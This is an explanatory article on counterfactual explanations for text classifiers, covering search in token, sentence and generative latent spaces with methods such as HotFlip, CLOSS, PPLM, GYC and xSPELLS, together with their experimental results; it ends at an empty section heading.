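# Counterfactual explanations for text classifiers by search in embedding space

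## Counterfactual explanations and what changes when the input is text

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a model's input that would have changed its output. Researchers use it mostly to explain classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as loan applications into granted and refused or reviews into positive and negative. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give what has become the standard example. A bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have received it with an income of £45,000. She now knows one fact on which the decision depended, though nothing about the inside of the bank's model, which may contain millions of numbers. That one fact may be enough for her to understand the refusal, contest it, or submit a better application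 later.

A loan application is a row of numbers, and several well-tested methods can search for the smallest change to those numbers that would change the decision. A text is a string of words, which the classifier turns into vectors (long lists of numbers that represent single words or the whole text). The same kind of search can run on these vectors, but it returns another vector, which people can't read. Most of the work on this subject concerns how to turn that vector back into something a person can use.

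### The search as a formula

Wachter and colleagues borrow from philosophy the idea of the closest possible world in which the outcome differs, and they turn it into an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the original input, $f$ the model and $y'$ the wanted output. The counterfactual is the $x'$ that minimises

$$\text{loss}(f(x'),\, y') + \lambda \cdot \text{distance}(x, x').$$

The loss is small when the model's output for $x'$ is near the target, the distance is small when $x'$ has stayed near $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. (In the original paper $\lambda$ multiplies the loss instead, and the search raises it until the output comes close enough to the target. Later authors often put it on the distance, as here. The trade-off is the same.)

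The two terms match the two properties that authors measure most often. *Validity* is whether the counterfactual receives the target class; over many inputs, it becomes a success rate or flip rate. *Proximity* is how close the counterfactual is to the original, measured in vector distance or, for a text, in the number of words changed. An input usually has many valid counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommend showing people several of them because the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change.

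A poorly chosen distance measure can produce unrealistic counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race (coded 0 or 1), their earlier grade average and their entrance-exam score, then searched for the changes that would bring each predicted score to the mean. With plain squared distance, the search returned a race of 0.3 for one student and 0.9 for another. They corrected this by running the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer result. But grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so changing the grade average nearly always added less distance, and one student's counterfactual had an average of −1.6. Dividing each squared difference by the spread of its feature brought the averages back into a normal range.

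The problem that produced a race of 0.3 is much worse with text. Running the search once per permitted value works for a feature with two values, but each word in a sentence can take tens of thousands of values.

### Three ways to search a table

The law-school experiment used gradient search on the features, which repeatedly computes how the objective changes with each feature and takes a small step that lowers it. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. This requires a model with usable gradients, which rules out the tree-based models that often do best on tabular data. A deeper weakness is that nothing in the formula restricts $x'$ to inputs that could exist. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling someone that she would have got her loan had her age been −10. With images, the same computation produces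 adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes that people can barely see but that flip the class. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and conclude that it matters at least as much for a counterfactual to come from a *possible* world as from a close one.

This missing property is called *plausibility*, meaning that the counterfactual could have come from the real data of the target class. Altmeyer (2026) points out in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* that real members of the target class generally lie some distance from the original, so making a counterfactual more plausible tends to move it further from the original.

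A simple way to get a plausible counterfactual is to find the closest training case with a different outcome and present it as the explanation, since that case is real. This method works with any classifier and finds an answer whenever the data contain a case with a different outcome. The definition of a different outcome varies between papers, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines the neighbour by the classifier's prediction, whereas *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) takes the nearest training case whose label differs from the prediction for the original. Under the second definition, if the classifier is wrong about the neighbour, it may assign both cases to the same class, and the neighbour is then not a counterfactual.

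Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, avoid this by considering only the training cases that the classifier gets right. They then use the neighbour as a stock of parts, copying its feature values into the original step by step, so that the result can stay closer to the original than the neighbour itself. In experiments on 40 datasets they found the trade-off that Altmeyer describes: a version of the algorithm tuned for plausibility lost proximity, and the other way round. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, add a warning about supply, since many commonly used datasets turned out to hold few cases that make good explanations as they stand. (For a text, the copying step has no obvious equivalent. Word seven of one review does not correspond to word seven of another.)

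Latent-space search is meant to combine the freedom of gradient steps with the realism of actual cases. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the input from that list. These lists make up the latent space, and the search takes gradient steps there instead of among the raw features. Because the decoder has learned to produce only things like its training data, most points near the compressed original should decode to something realistic.

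Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) do this in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. Their method, REVISE, compresses the original, steps through the latent space, decodes, and stops when the classifier gives the decoded case the wanted outcome. *Latent-CF*, by Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), presents a simpler version without a distance term. It starts at the original's position and stops once the predicted probability is near the target. For one loan application, Latent-CF lowered the predicted chance of default from 94.6% to 48.5% by cutting the loan from $22,000 to $12,600 and raising the credit score from 589 to 656, with income almost unchanged. Plain gradient search on the same application raised the income from $51,000 to $79,500. CLUE, by Antorán and colleagues, works similarly but looks for the change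 that would make the model more certain, which need not flip the class.

The decoder can still produce contradictory results. One REVISE result in Joshi and colleagues' paper describes a credit-card client whose most recent bill, about 2,060, was larger than their highest bill in six months, about 1,549. A short step in latent space can also change many features, as Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) observe in *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*.

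At every step of the search, REVISE and Latent-CF use the classifier to score the *decoded* case, which is the row of numbers the applicant will read. The search therefore cannot end on a point that flips the class in latent space but not once decoded. Scoring the decoded case at every step is hard when the input is text.

### From words to a class score

Counterfactuals for text predate the loan example. In 2013, David Martens and Foster Provost published a method that removes words from a web page until a classifier stops labelling the page as adult content. Brughmans and colleagues note that some regard it as the first formal counterfactual method of any kind. The result of deleting words is easy to read, but difficulties start when we try to follow a gradient for text, as Wachter and colleagues do for numbers.

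A current text classifier works in stages. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in a fixed vocabulary. The token's entry number picks out one row of a large table, and that row is the token embedding, the vector that stands for this token at the model's input. BERT, a widely used model that Google released in 2018, has a table of about 30,000 rows with 768 numbers in each (in its smaller version). The encoder, nowadays usually a transformer, then combines the token embeddings so that each position's vector reflects the words around it, and it boils the whole list down to a single vector $z$, the sentence embedding. Last comes the classifier head. In the simplest case it is a linear model of the kind set out by Dobiczek, in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, a master's thesis of 2024. It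 computes a score

$$s = w \cdot z + b,$$

and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability. A positive score means one class, a negative score the other.

Every step after the table lookup is smooth, so one can calculate how the score responds to a small change in $z$ or, by working backwards through the encoder, in any token embedding. The calculation cannot continue back through the lookup, because entry numbers are whole numbers in an arbitrary order, and entry 4,012 does not lie between its neighbours in meaning. A gradient step can move the vector for "good" slightly in the direction that lowers the score, but the new vector lies between the rows of the table, and no token in the vocabulary has it.

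This is the same problem as the race value of 0.3 in the law-school data, but it occurs at every position in the sentence, and each position has 30,000 permitted values instead of two. Wachter and colleagues fixed it by trying each permitted value. For a text of twenty tokens, trying every combination would take about $10^{89}$ runs.

### Three places that share the name "embedding space"

Searching "in embedding space" or "in latent space" can mean quite different things, and treating the results as comparable causes a good deal of confusion.

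Some methods search the token embeddings, which represent the text as a list of vectors, one for each position, and shift some or all of them. These vectors belong to the classifier, and each still corresponds to a position in the original text, so it is clear which word a given shift affects. However, the search has to differentiate through the whole encoder, and the shifted vectors generally don't match any words.

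Other methods search the sentence embedding, where the whole text is one point. This search is by far the easiest because only the classifier head remains between the vector and the score. When the head is linear, the shortest path to the other class can be found with simple geometry. But a sentence embedding has no token positions, so a step of a given length might correspond to a change of topic, tone, or a single adjective. It might also lead to a point that matches no text, since the encoder produces vectors only for texts, and those vectors need not fill the space around them.

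The search can also run in the latent space of a separate generative model, which carries the setting of REVISE and Latent-CF over to language. This model is trained to compress and rebuild texts, and the search moves through its vectors, which the classifier never computes. Zhao and colleagues cite xSPELLS, a method for short texts that searches such a space with the help of a decision tree. Dobiczek (2025), in *Applying Counterfactual Explanations in Evolving Scenarios and Expert Domains*, also counts PPLM as "latent decoding". PPLM adjusts the internal state of the language model GPT-2 while it generates text. The great advantage of a separate generative model is its decoder, which turns vectors back into text that the classifier can score. But the decoder has to choose words, and a gradient does not pass through that choice, so the smooth search of the tabular methods does not carry over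 unchanged.

The difference also affects what we can conclude about the classifier. If a small step in the sentence embedding flips the class, the classifier's head is sensitive to that step. When the step is taken in some other model's latent space, whether it counts as small depends on that model.

### Embed, search, return to text

Dobiczek describes the method in three steps: embed the text, search the latent space, and select the closest embedding. The search can use gradients and change many words at once, which is slow to do by deleting or substituting one word at a time. It produces a counterfactual embedding, a vector that the classifier's head assigns to the target class. There are two ways to get from this vector back to text. Selecting the closest embedding returns a text that already exists, while decoding, also called inversion, uses a model to write a new text whose embedding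 should match the vector.

Either way, the text needs a re-encoding check, which runs it through the full classifier, from tokens to head, to see which class comes out. The check is needed because the text may not be a valid counterfactual, even though the embedding it replaces is valid by construction.

Counterfactuals for text must also be *fluent*, a requirement that does not apply to tables. Fluent text is well-formed language, which Dobiczek defines as having correct grammar and spelling, ordinary use of terms and names, and no unfinished sentences. Fluency is not the same as plausibility. In Dobiczek's study, central-bank staff judged counterfactuals for sentences from the communications of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, where a "hawkish" sentence leans towards tighter policy and a "dovish" one towards looser policy. Dobiczek reports that their comments suggest a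 misplaced technical term can make a sentence less plausible than having no technical terms would, though a lay reader might well have called the same sentence fluent.

An explanation has *faithfulness* if it reflects what the classifier has learned rather than what a helper model has learned. Faithfulness is rarely in question when a counterfactual changes two numbers in a loan application and no helper model is involved. It becomes a concern when a language model writes the counterfactual, because the language model has already learned what a negative review looks like and can write one with little guidance from the classifier. Altmeyer argues that faithfulness should come before plausibility where the two conflict.

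### An example in two dimensions

Real sentence embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show where the recipe fails. Suppose the head has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and offset $b = 0.5$, so that a text at $(z_1, z_2)$ has the score $2z_1 - z_2 + 0.5$. A positive score means "positive review". The text to explain is at $z = (1, 0.5)$ and has a score of 2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88.

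The shortest way to lower a linear score is to move straight against $w$. The squared length of $w$ is 5, so the boundary, where the score is zero, lies at

$$z - \tfrac{2}{5}\,w = (1, 0.5) - (0.8, -0.4) = (0.2,\ 0.9).$$

A step slightly beyond it, $z - \tfrac{1}{2}w$, ends at $z' = (0, 1)$ with a score of −0.5. This is the counterfactual embedding.

The formula of Wachter and colleagues gives points on the same line. With a target score of −0.5, squared error and squared distance, the minimiser is $z - \alpha w$, where $\alpha = 2.5/(5+\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, this is almost $(0, 1)$. A larger weight $\lambda$ on distance keeps the result closer to $z$ but can prevent the class from changing. At $\lambda = 1.25$ the result is exactly on the boundary, and at $\lambda = 2$ the score is still +0.21, so the class does not change.

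The next step is to map $z'$ back to text. Suppose that only two real texts lie near $z'$, at $A = (0.3, 0.6)$ and $B = (-0.4, 1.4)$.

| Point | Position | Score | Distance from the original | Distance from $z'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | (1, 0.5) | +2.0 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Point on the boundary | (0.2, 0.9) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Counterfactual embedding $z'$ | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1.12 | 0 |
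| Text A | (0.3, 0.6) | +0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Text B | (−0.4, 1.4) | −1.7 | 1.66 | 0.57 |

Selecting the closest embedding gives A. The classifier gives A a score of +0.5, so A is still a positive review and the explanation fails the re-encoding check, even though the search itself worked. B does flip the classification, but it is about 1.5 times as far from the original as $z'$ is, and its probability of being positive is 0.15, compared with 0.38 for $z'$. A reader comparing B with the original will see a bigger change than the classifier needed and can't tell which part of it flipped the classification.

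A and B are almost equally far from $z'$, but in different directions. The gap from $z'$ to A is $(0.3, -0.4)$, which points back towards the positive side and adds exactly 1 to the score. The gap to B points the other way and subtracts 1.2. So a small miss can undo the flip while a larger one preserves it, depending on the miss's direction relative to $w$ and how far past the boundary the search went. Using a decoder doesn't prevent this. If the text it writes re-encodes to the position of A, the flip is lost, however well the text reads.

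Researchers have addressed this difficulty in four ways. Some decode the vector by training or reusing a language model to write a text that fits it, and accept that the text's embedding will differ somewhat from the target. Others choose an existing text from a collection, based on both the classifier's prediction for it and its distance in embedding space. A few derive the explanation directly from the vector, for instance from the direction in which it moved. Many avoid embedding space as far as they can by editing the words themselves and running the classifier on each candidate, so they never have to turn a vector back into text.

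## Optimising word embeddings and reading the result through a language model

Supporters of searching the token embeddings combine the classifier's gradient with a language model. For every position in a text, the gradient gives the direction in which that position's vector should move to raise the score of the target class. It comes from the model being explained, and a single backward pass computes it for the whole text. The gradient contains no information about whether a word suits the sentence, but a language model has learned which words are likely in which places. BERT and similar classifiers were language models before they were trained to classify, so one network can supply both the gradient and the word predictions. The search moves the embeddings along the gradient, and the language model proposes words that fit the moved vectors.

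### Ranking real words by gradient

The oldest method in this family leaves the embeddings where they are. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient only to rank swaps between real tokens. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current word, $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the target class's score at that position. If the score changed in a straight line, the swap would raise it by

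$$g \cdot (e_b - e_a).$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues write this with one-hot vectors, which have a one at the token's entry number and zeros elsewhere. This is equivalent for a model with an embedding table. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap. A text of 60 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 1.8 million estimates.

The ranking does not account for whether a word fits the sentence. As an invented example, suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and the gradient towards "negative review" is (−2, 1). Replacing "good" with "dull", at (−0.5, 0.4), gives an estimated gain of 3.2. Replacing it with "purple", at (−0.8, 1.0), gives 4.4, so "purple" ranks higher.

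The estimate is also rough, because the gradient is accurate only near the old word's embedding and a swap moves far from it. HotFlip partly compensates with a beam search, which keeps several promising, partly edited texts, recomputes the gradient for each, and then makes another swap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip to attack classifiers, mainly ones that read text letter by letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched a classifier's label for one news item from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Word-level classifiers are harder to attack because the new word has to preserve the meaning. The researchers therefore allowed a swap only if the two words' embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction and the words were the same part of speech, among other restrictions. Under these restrictions, HotFlip produced 41 successful examples, or 2% of the film-review sentences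 that the classifier had labelled correctly.

A counterfactual doesn't need these restrictions. Replacing "good" with "bad" is useless as an attack because a human reader changes their verdict along with the classifier, but it works well as an explanation.

### CLOSS step by step

*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) presents a method called CLOSS. It optimises the embeddings, then collects candidate words, estimates how useful each one is, and searches for a combination that changes the predicted class.

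Let $e_j$ be the original embedding at position $j$, $e'_j$ the altered one, $E'$ the whole altered list, $M$ the classifier and $y'$ the target class. CLOSS minimises

$$\text{CE}(M(E'),\, y') + \sum_j |e'_j - e_j|.$$

The cross-entropy, CE, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches one. The sum is the distance term from the formula of Wachter and colleagues, without the squaring. With squared distance, many small shifts add less to the sum than one large shift of the same total size, so the search would spread the change thinly over the whole review. The unsquared version, an L1 or LASSO penalty, depends only on the total size of the shifts, so the change tends to collect in the few places where it affects the predicted class most.

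The optimisation runs for $K$ steps, 30 by default, and CLOSS keeps the embeddings from every step. Pope and Fern keep them all because the final embeddings depend on when the search stops, and because the full path yields a wider range of candidates.

A language-model head then turns these vectors into words. During BERT's original training, such a head took the encoder's output at each position and scored how likely each vocabulary entry was to appear there. To turn BERT into a classifier, developers replace this head with a classifier head and train the network further, which changes the encoder. The original language-model head was trained on the old encoder's vectors, so Pope and Fern keep the classifier's encoder and retrain the language-model head to work with it. They train it on the same 1,000 texts that they want to explain. This is quick, but it means that the head suggests changes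 to texts it was trained on.

After each step, CLOSS passes the embeddings through the encoder and the retrained head. For each position, it then adds the highest-scoring word that is neither the original nor already listed to a list of candidates. Thirty steps therefore produce thirty candidates per position, and CLOSS does not decode the optimised embeddings directly into a finished sentence.

Choosing among the candidates one at a time would miss changes that work only together. In one review that Pope and Fern print, "this looks like nothing" became "this hits like everything", and each of the two edits seems to depend on the other. To catch such pairs they borrow the Shapley value from game theory, which measures how much a player adds to a team, averaged over the teams the player could join. Here a player is a single word substitution $s$, a team (or coalition) $L$ is a set of substitutions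 made at once, and its value $V(L)$ is how far it moves the classifier's score towards the target. CLOSS estimates

$$\text{SV}(s) = \overline{V}_{\text{with } s} - \overline{V}_{\text{without } s},$$

the average value of the coalitions that contain $s$ minus the average value of those that don't.

Computing this exactly is infeasible. In a 60-token review where at most 15% of tokens may change, CLOSS uses the gradient to pick the nine most influential positions. With thirty candidates for each position, there are 270 possible substitutions and about 100 million ways to change just four positions at once. CLOSS instead samples coalitions of substitutions half as large as the permitted number of changes, enough for each substitution to appear about five times. Because each run of the classifier tests several substitutions together, 300 runs are enough for a text of any length.

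The last stage is another beam search, over real text. It starts from the original and adds substitutions with high Shapley values. It runs each edited text through the classifier and keeps the 15 with the highest value of the target class's score minus the fraction of tokens changed. As soon as the classifier assigns one of them to the target class, the search stops and returns it. Every counterfactual from CLOSS has therefore passed the re-encoding check. A failure means the search found no text that flips the class within the limit.

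### The experiments of 2021

Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on sentiment classification, using 1,000 IMDB film reviews of at most 100 words each, and on QNLI, where a classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. For each task they used a BERT classifier and one based on RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. All four classifiers were more than 90% accurate. No method could change more than 15% of the tokens.

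They compared CLOSS mostly with attack methods because they found no counterfactual methods with public code. To make the comparison fairer, they removed the rules that force an attack to preserve meaning, which cut the failure rate of one method, BAE, from 69.4% to 16.6% on IMDB with RoBERTa. They also widened HotFlip's beam from 10 to 100 and made it try different positions, which cut its failure rate on the same reviews from 37% to 7.1%.

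The table gives the failure rate, the share of tokens changed and the perplexity for CLOSS and the two closest competing methods. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the language model GPT-2, and a lower value usually means more fluent writing. BERT-Attack uses no gradients and takes its candidates from BERT's predictions for the original text.

| Data and classifier | CLOSS | Tuned HotFlip | BERT-Attack, unrestricted |
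|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 4.2%, 3.1%, 72.4 | 7.1%, 5.1%, 122 | 6.3%, 4.4%, 78.2 |
| IMDB, BERT | 4.1%, 2.8%, 98.9 | 4.5%, 4.2%, 129 | 22.2%, 4.7%, 120 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 5.1%, 3.3%, 92.4 | 3.4%, 4.0%, 125 | 6.7%, 4.0%, 87.1 |
| QNLI, BERT | 3.5%, 3.3%, 143 | 2.1%, 3.8%, 178 | 4.9%, 3.8%, 156 |

The reviews average 57 words, so a change of 3.1% is about two words. CLOSS's advantage over HotFlip is mainly in fluency, where one would expect a language model to help, and HotFlip failed less often on QNLI. BERT-Attack comes fairly close to CLOSS on three of the four rows without using a gradient, which weakens the case that the gradient is what matters.

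Eight people ranked the outputs of the three methods by grammatical correctness for 100 short reviews on which all three had succeeded with BERT. CLOSS had an average rank of 1.54, BERT-Attack 1.68 and HotFlip 2.50. Pope and Fern report a statistically significant difference between CLOSS and HotFlip, but give no such result for the much smaller gap between CLOSS and BERT-Attack. The raters judged only grammar, so their rankings don't measure whether the counterfactuals helped anyone understand the classifier.

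Some individual results are informative about the classifiers. The prediction for a glowing review of a *Columbo* episode flipped to negative when "best" became "worst", even though all the other praise remained. On QNLI, replacing "last" with "new" in a question about Luther's last sermon was enough to change the prediction from "answered by the passage" to "not answered". Changing "commentators" to "agreements" in a question gave it a word in common with the passage, and the prediction changed from "not answered" to "answered". Pope and Fern conclude that the model relies heavily on overlapping words.

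Other edits are tiny and flip the class, but a reader learns little from them because they contain words that don't exist. "I loved this mini series" became "I lovedoo mini series", and "this underrated movie" became "thisecrated movie". Pope and Fern suggest that CLOSS may sometimes destroy a phrase this way because it can only substitute tokens, not delete them.

### How much the gradient contributes

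Pope and Fern also ran CLOSS with parts removed. The failure rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Version | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | QNLI, RoBERTa | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLOSS | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Language-model head not retrained | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| No optimisation of embeddings | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| No Shapley values | 9.4 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 6.4 |

Removing the Shapley values worsened the results most. On IMDB with RoBERTa, it also raised the share of changed tokens from 3.1% to 5.7% and the perplexity from 72.4 to 84.5. Removing the optimisation hardly affected the share of changed tokens (3.25%) and made the text more fluent, with a perplexity of 63.3. Pope and Fern think that optimised embeddings flip the class more readily but can be unlike any the language model was trained on, and they recommend the version without optimisation where natural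 text matters most.

The version without optimisation also lacks full CLOSS's retrained head, because it takes its candidates from the original pretrained language model. It is better compared with the version in the second row, which optimises the embeddings but keeps the original head. Of these two, the optimised version fails less often in three of the four settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and more often on QNLI with RoBERTa. No version combines the retrained head with unoptimised embeddings, so these experiments can't isolate what the gradient steps add. They do suggest that the careful search over real words contributes more to CLOSS's success than the movement through embedding space.

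That search takes a lot of computation. On IMDB with RoBERTa, CLOSS ran the classifier 558 times per review, compared with 305 for tuned HotFlip and 277 for BERT-Attack. Even more computation would remove most of the remaining failures. Raising $K$ from 30 to 300 cut the failure rate in that setting from 4.2% to 0.4%, while taking ten times as many Shapley samples cut it only to 2.1%. Pope and Fern infer that many failures occur because no suitable word is among the candidates.

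These results date from 2021 and come from classifiers that are now old. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prompt a large language model to write the altered texts, without using the classifier's gradient. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sentence and its true label, and prompts it to flip the sentiment with as small a change as possible. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write variants of a text and treats the classifier as a black box. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model classifies a paragraph and then writes a counterfactual to its own answer. In the example printed with the prompts, a "dull, predictable" film that "failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", a much larger edit than the one or two words that CLOSS typically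 changes.

An objective close to that of CLOSS is still in use for images. *MaskDiME* (2026) combines a classification loss with an L1 penalty and a measure of visual similarity, and follows the gradient through an image generator. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the method does not have to choose among discrete words as a text method does.

### Steering a text generator

The gradient can also steer a language model as it generates text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this technique, called PPLM, to control the topic or sentiment of new text. Later researchers adapted it to generate counterfactuals.

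PPLM works on GPT-2, which writes one token at a time. For every token so far, each layer of GPT-2 stores a key and a value, two vectors that later tokens consult. The key determines how much attention a later token pays to this one, and the value is the information it then receives. Together these stored vectors make up the history $H_t$, and everything GPT-2 writes next depends on the earlier text only through them. PPLM adds a shift $\Delta H_t$, which starts at zero, and updates it by

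$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t) \rVert^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $a$ is the wanted attribute, such as positive sentiment, and $p(a \mid \cdot)$ is the probability a small classifier assigns to it. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ controls how much the gradient's length affects the update. After three to ten such steps, GPT-2 computes new probabilities for the next token from the shifted history, PPLM samples a token, and the process repeats.

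The sentiment classifier has to use the next token, but a gradient can't pass through the choice of a token. Dathathri and colleagues instead feed forward the whole probability distribution, which amounts to an average of the possible next embeddings. They acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate.

Without a constraint, the update soon produces unnatural text that fools the small classifier. PPLM therefore also penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the shifted model's word probabilities have moved from those of plain GPT-2. When it samples a token, it also blends the two sets of probabilities, so that words that are very unlikely under plain GPT-2 remain unlikely. Human raters found the wanted sentiment far more often with steering than without it. *DocVCE* (2025) reports that plain classifier guidance generally produces adversarial examples for document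 images too, and filters the classifier's gradients by comparing them with those of the image generator.

Plain PPLM is a flawed source of counterfactuals because it continues a prefix without access to the rest of the original text. The KL term keeps the continuation close to what GPT-2 would have generated anyway, which may not resemble the original. Dobiczek gave PPLM the first fifth of each central-bank sentence, up to ten words, and the continuation of one sentence about unemployment and part-time work was about workers' compensation and unpaid job training.

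Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2020), in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, deal with this by first reconstructing the original text. Their method, GYC, looks for a shift of the history that makes GPT-2 reproduce it, then steers towards the new class. When they optimised all the words at once, the gradient was strongest at the last word and the other words were never recovered correctly. They succeeded by recovering the words from left to right, moving on when a word was correct and going back if an earlier one was lost. GYC then cuts the weight on reconstruction from 1 to 0.02, so that the text can change, and adds a term that rewards variety.

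On Yelp restaurant reviews, GYC's outputs had an average similarity to the original of 0.61, where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.31 for a version of PPLM that steers by a word list and received only the first two words of each review. GYC turned "The wait staff is lazy and never asks if we need anything" into a sentence about staff and volunteers who are always ready to help, while PPLM continued "The wait" with "is over". GYC sometimes loses the original meaning too, as when it turned "I have a great experience here" into "I have this dish".

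Madaan, Bedathur and Saha's method CASPer, from *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022), avoids the separate reconstruction by replacing GPT-2 with BART, a model trained to rebuild the text it receives. CASPer shifts BART's last hidden layer, just before the choice of each word, over about 100 gradient steps. Since unmodified BART would return the original almost word for word, the KL term keeps the output close to the original as well as fluent. On Yelp the similarity rose to 0.20, from 0.06 for PPLM, though HotFlip reached 0.37 by changing single words. The main comparison leaves out how often CASPer's texts change a classifier's decision. Dobiczek left both GYC and CASPer out of his tests because their code wasn't public.

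PPLM, GYC and CASPer search the generator's embedding space, whereas CLOSS searches that of the classifier under explanation. The gradient, too, usually comes from a model other than that classifier. PPLM uses a single-layer sentiment classifier trained on GPT-2's output vectors. GYC uses a simple classifier that averages word embeddings and must share GPT-2's vocabulary because it takes GPT-2's word probabilities directly as input. GYC can also steer with a classifier that accepts only finished text, by sampling sentences and rewarding those that score well, but it then gets no gradient from that classifier. Madaan and colleagues report that 70% of GYC's outputs on Yelp changed class, as measured by XLNet, a separate network not used for steering.

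## Changing a whole-sentence vector and decoding it into text

CLOSS can only substitute tokens, so its counterfactuals keep the original's length and word order. It can turn "best" into "worst", but it can't drop a clause or move a phrase to the front. Searching over sentence embeddings avoids this limit. If one vector represents the meaning of a whole text, changing the vector changes the meaning, and a decoder can express the new meaning with different words, word order and length.

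Some properties of a text also have no fixed list of words to swap. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) make this argument about gender in biographies. Changing the pronouns and the name may leave subtler cues, such as which achievements the biographer chose to mention. An encoder trained on a lot of text has learned many of these cues, and shifting the vector it produces can change them together without anyone listing them.

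This approach depends on a good decoder. One option is to train an encoder and a decoder together as an autoencoder and search its latent space. Another is to take an existing encoder and train a model to reconstruct text from its vectors.

### Sampling around a text with xSPELLS

xSPELLS, the method for short texts that searches with the help of a decision tree, comes from Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020), in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*. It needs no gradient and no access to the classifier's insides, only the labels that the classifier gives to texts.

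Its latent space is that of a variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary autoencoder can leave regions of the space that decode to nonsense because no training text was encoded there. A VAE encodes each text as a small cloud of points (formally, a Gaussian distribution) and draws one point from it. The decoder has to rebuild the text from whichever point is drawn, while an extra term in the training loss pulls all the clouds towards one common distribution. This should leave few empty regions between them.

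To explain a text, xSPELLS encodes it as a vector of 500 numbers, generates 600 random points in the latent space and keeps the 200 nearest to that vector. It decodes these 200 into texts and runs the classifier on each. If one class makes up less than 40% of the results, it adds artificial points of that class. It then fits a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests on the latent numbers, that reproduces the classifier's labels for these points. The original text's path through the tree gives a rule, such as "number 17 is below 0.4 and number 203 is above 1.1" (an invented example).

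xSPELLS uses this rule only to choose texts and doesn't show it to the reader, because nobody could say in words what latent number 17 means. It searches for points that break the rule and whose decoded text the classifier puts in a different class. It prints the texts of the five nearest as "counter-exemplars". It also prints five "exemplars", which follow the original's path and keep its class, and the most frequent words in each group. As with REVISE and Latent-CF, the classifier labels decoded texts, so every counter-exemplar has already passed the re-encoding check.

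Lampridis and colleagues tested xSPELLS on 5,593 tweets, labelled as hate speech or neutral, and on 10,660 short texts about films. They used it to explain two classifiers, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network. They trained the VAEs on 1,048 tweets and 1,998 film texts, which is very little data for a model that has to generate English text.

For the negative film text "Eccentric enough to stave off doldrums, Caruso's self-conscious debut is also eminently forgettable", the counter-exemplars from xSPELLS include "A story of musical and character and love" and "It is a movie fun for fans who cant stop". For a tweet that insults Californians, xSPELLS returned "This is why i love birds" and "Wait did take my brownies". The classifier assigns all of these to the other class, but they share hardly any words with the originals, so a reader can't tell which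 part of the original mattered.

Lampridis and colleagues nevertheless report that the tree agreed with the classifier on 97% to 98% of the points around a text. LIME, an older method that deletes words at random and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses, reached 62% to 92% on the same kind of measure. The comparison favours xSPELLS, though, because the formula scores the tree on the neighbourhood it learned from, and the software's default settings let a tree grow until it fits its training points almost perfectly. A high score is therefore almost guaranteed and is little evidence of how the classifier treats other texts nearby.

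A separate test used a simple program as a stand-in for a human reader. The program received a few exemplars and counter-exemplars and predicted the classifier's label for the original text by finding the most similar of them. It did better with xSPELLS's texts than with random training texts, especially when it had only one or two from each class. No people took part in the evaluation, and Lampridis and colleagues write that a study with human participants is still needed.

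### Why a short step can replace every word

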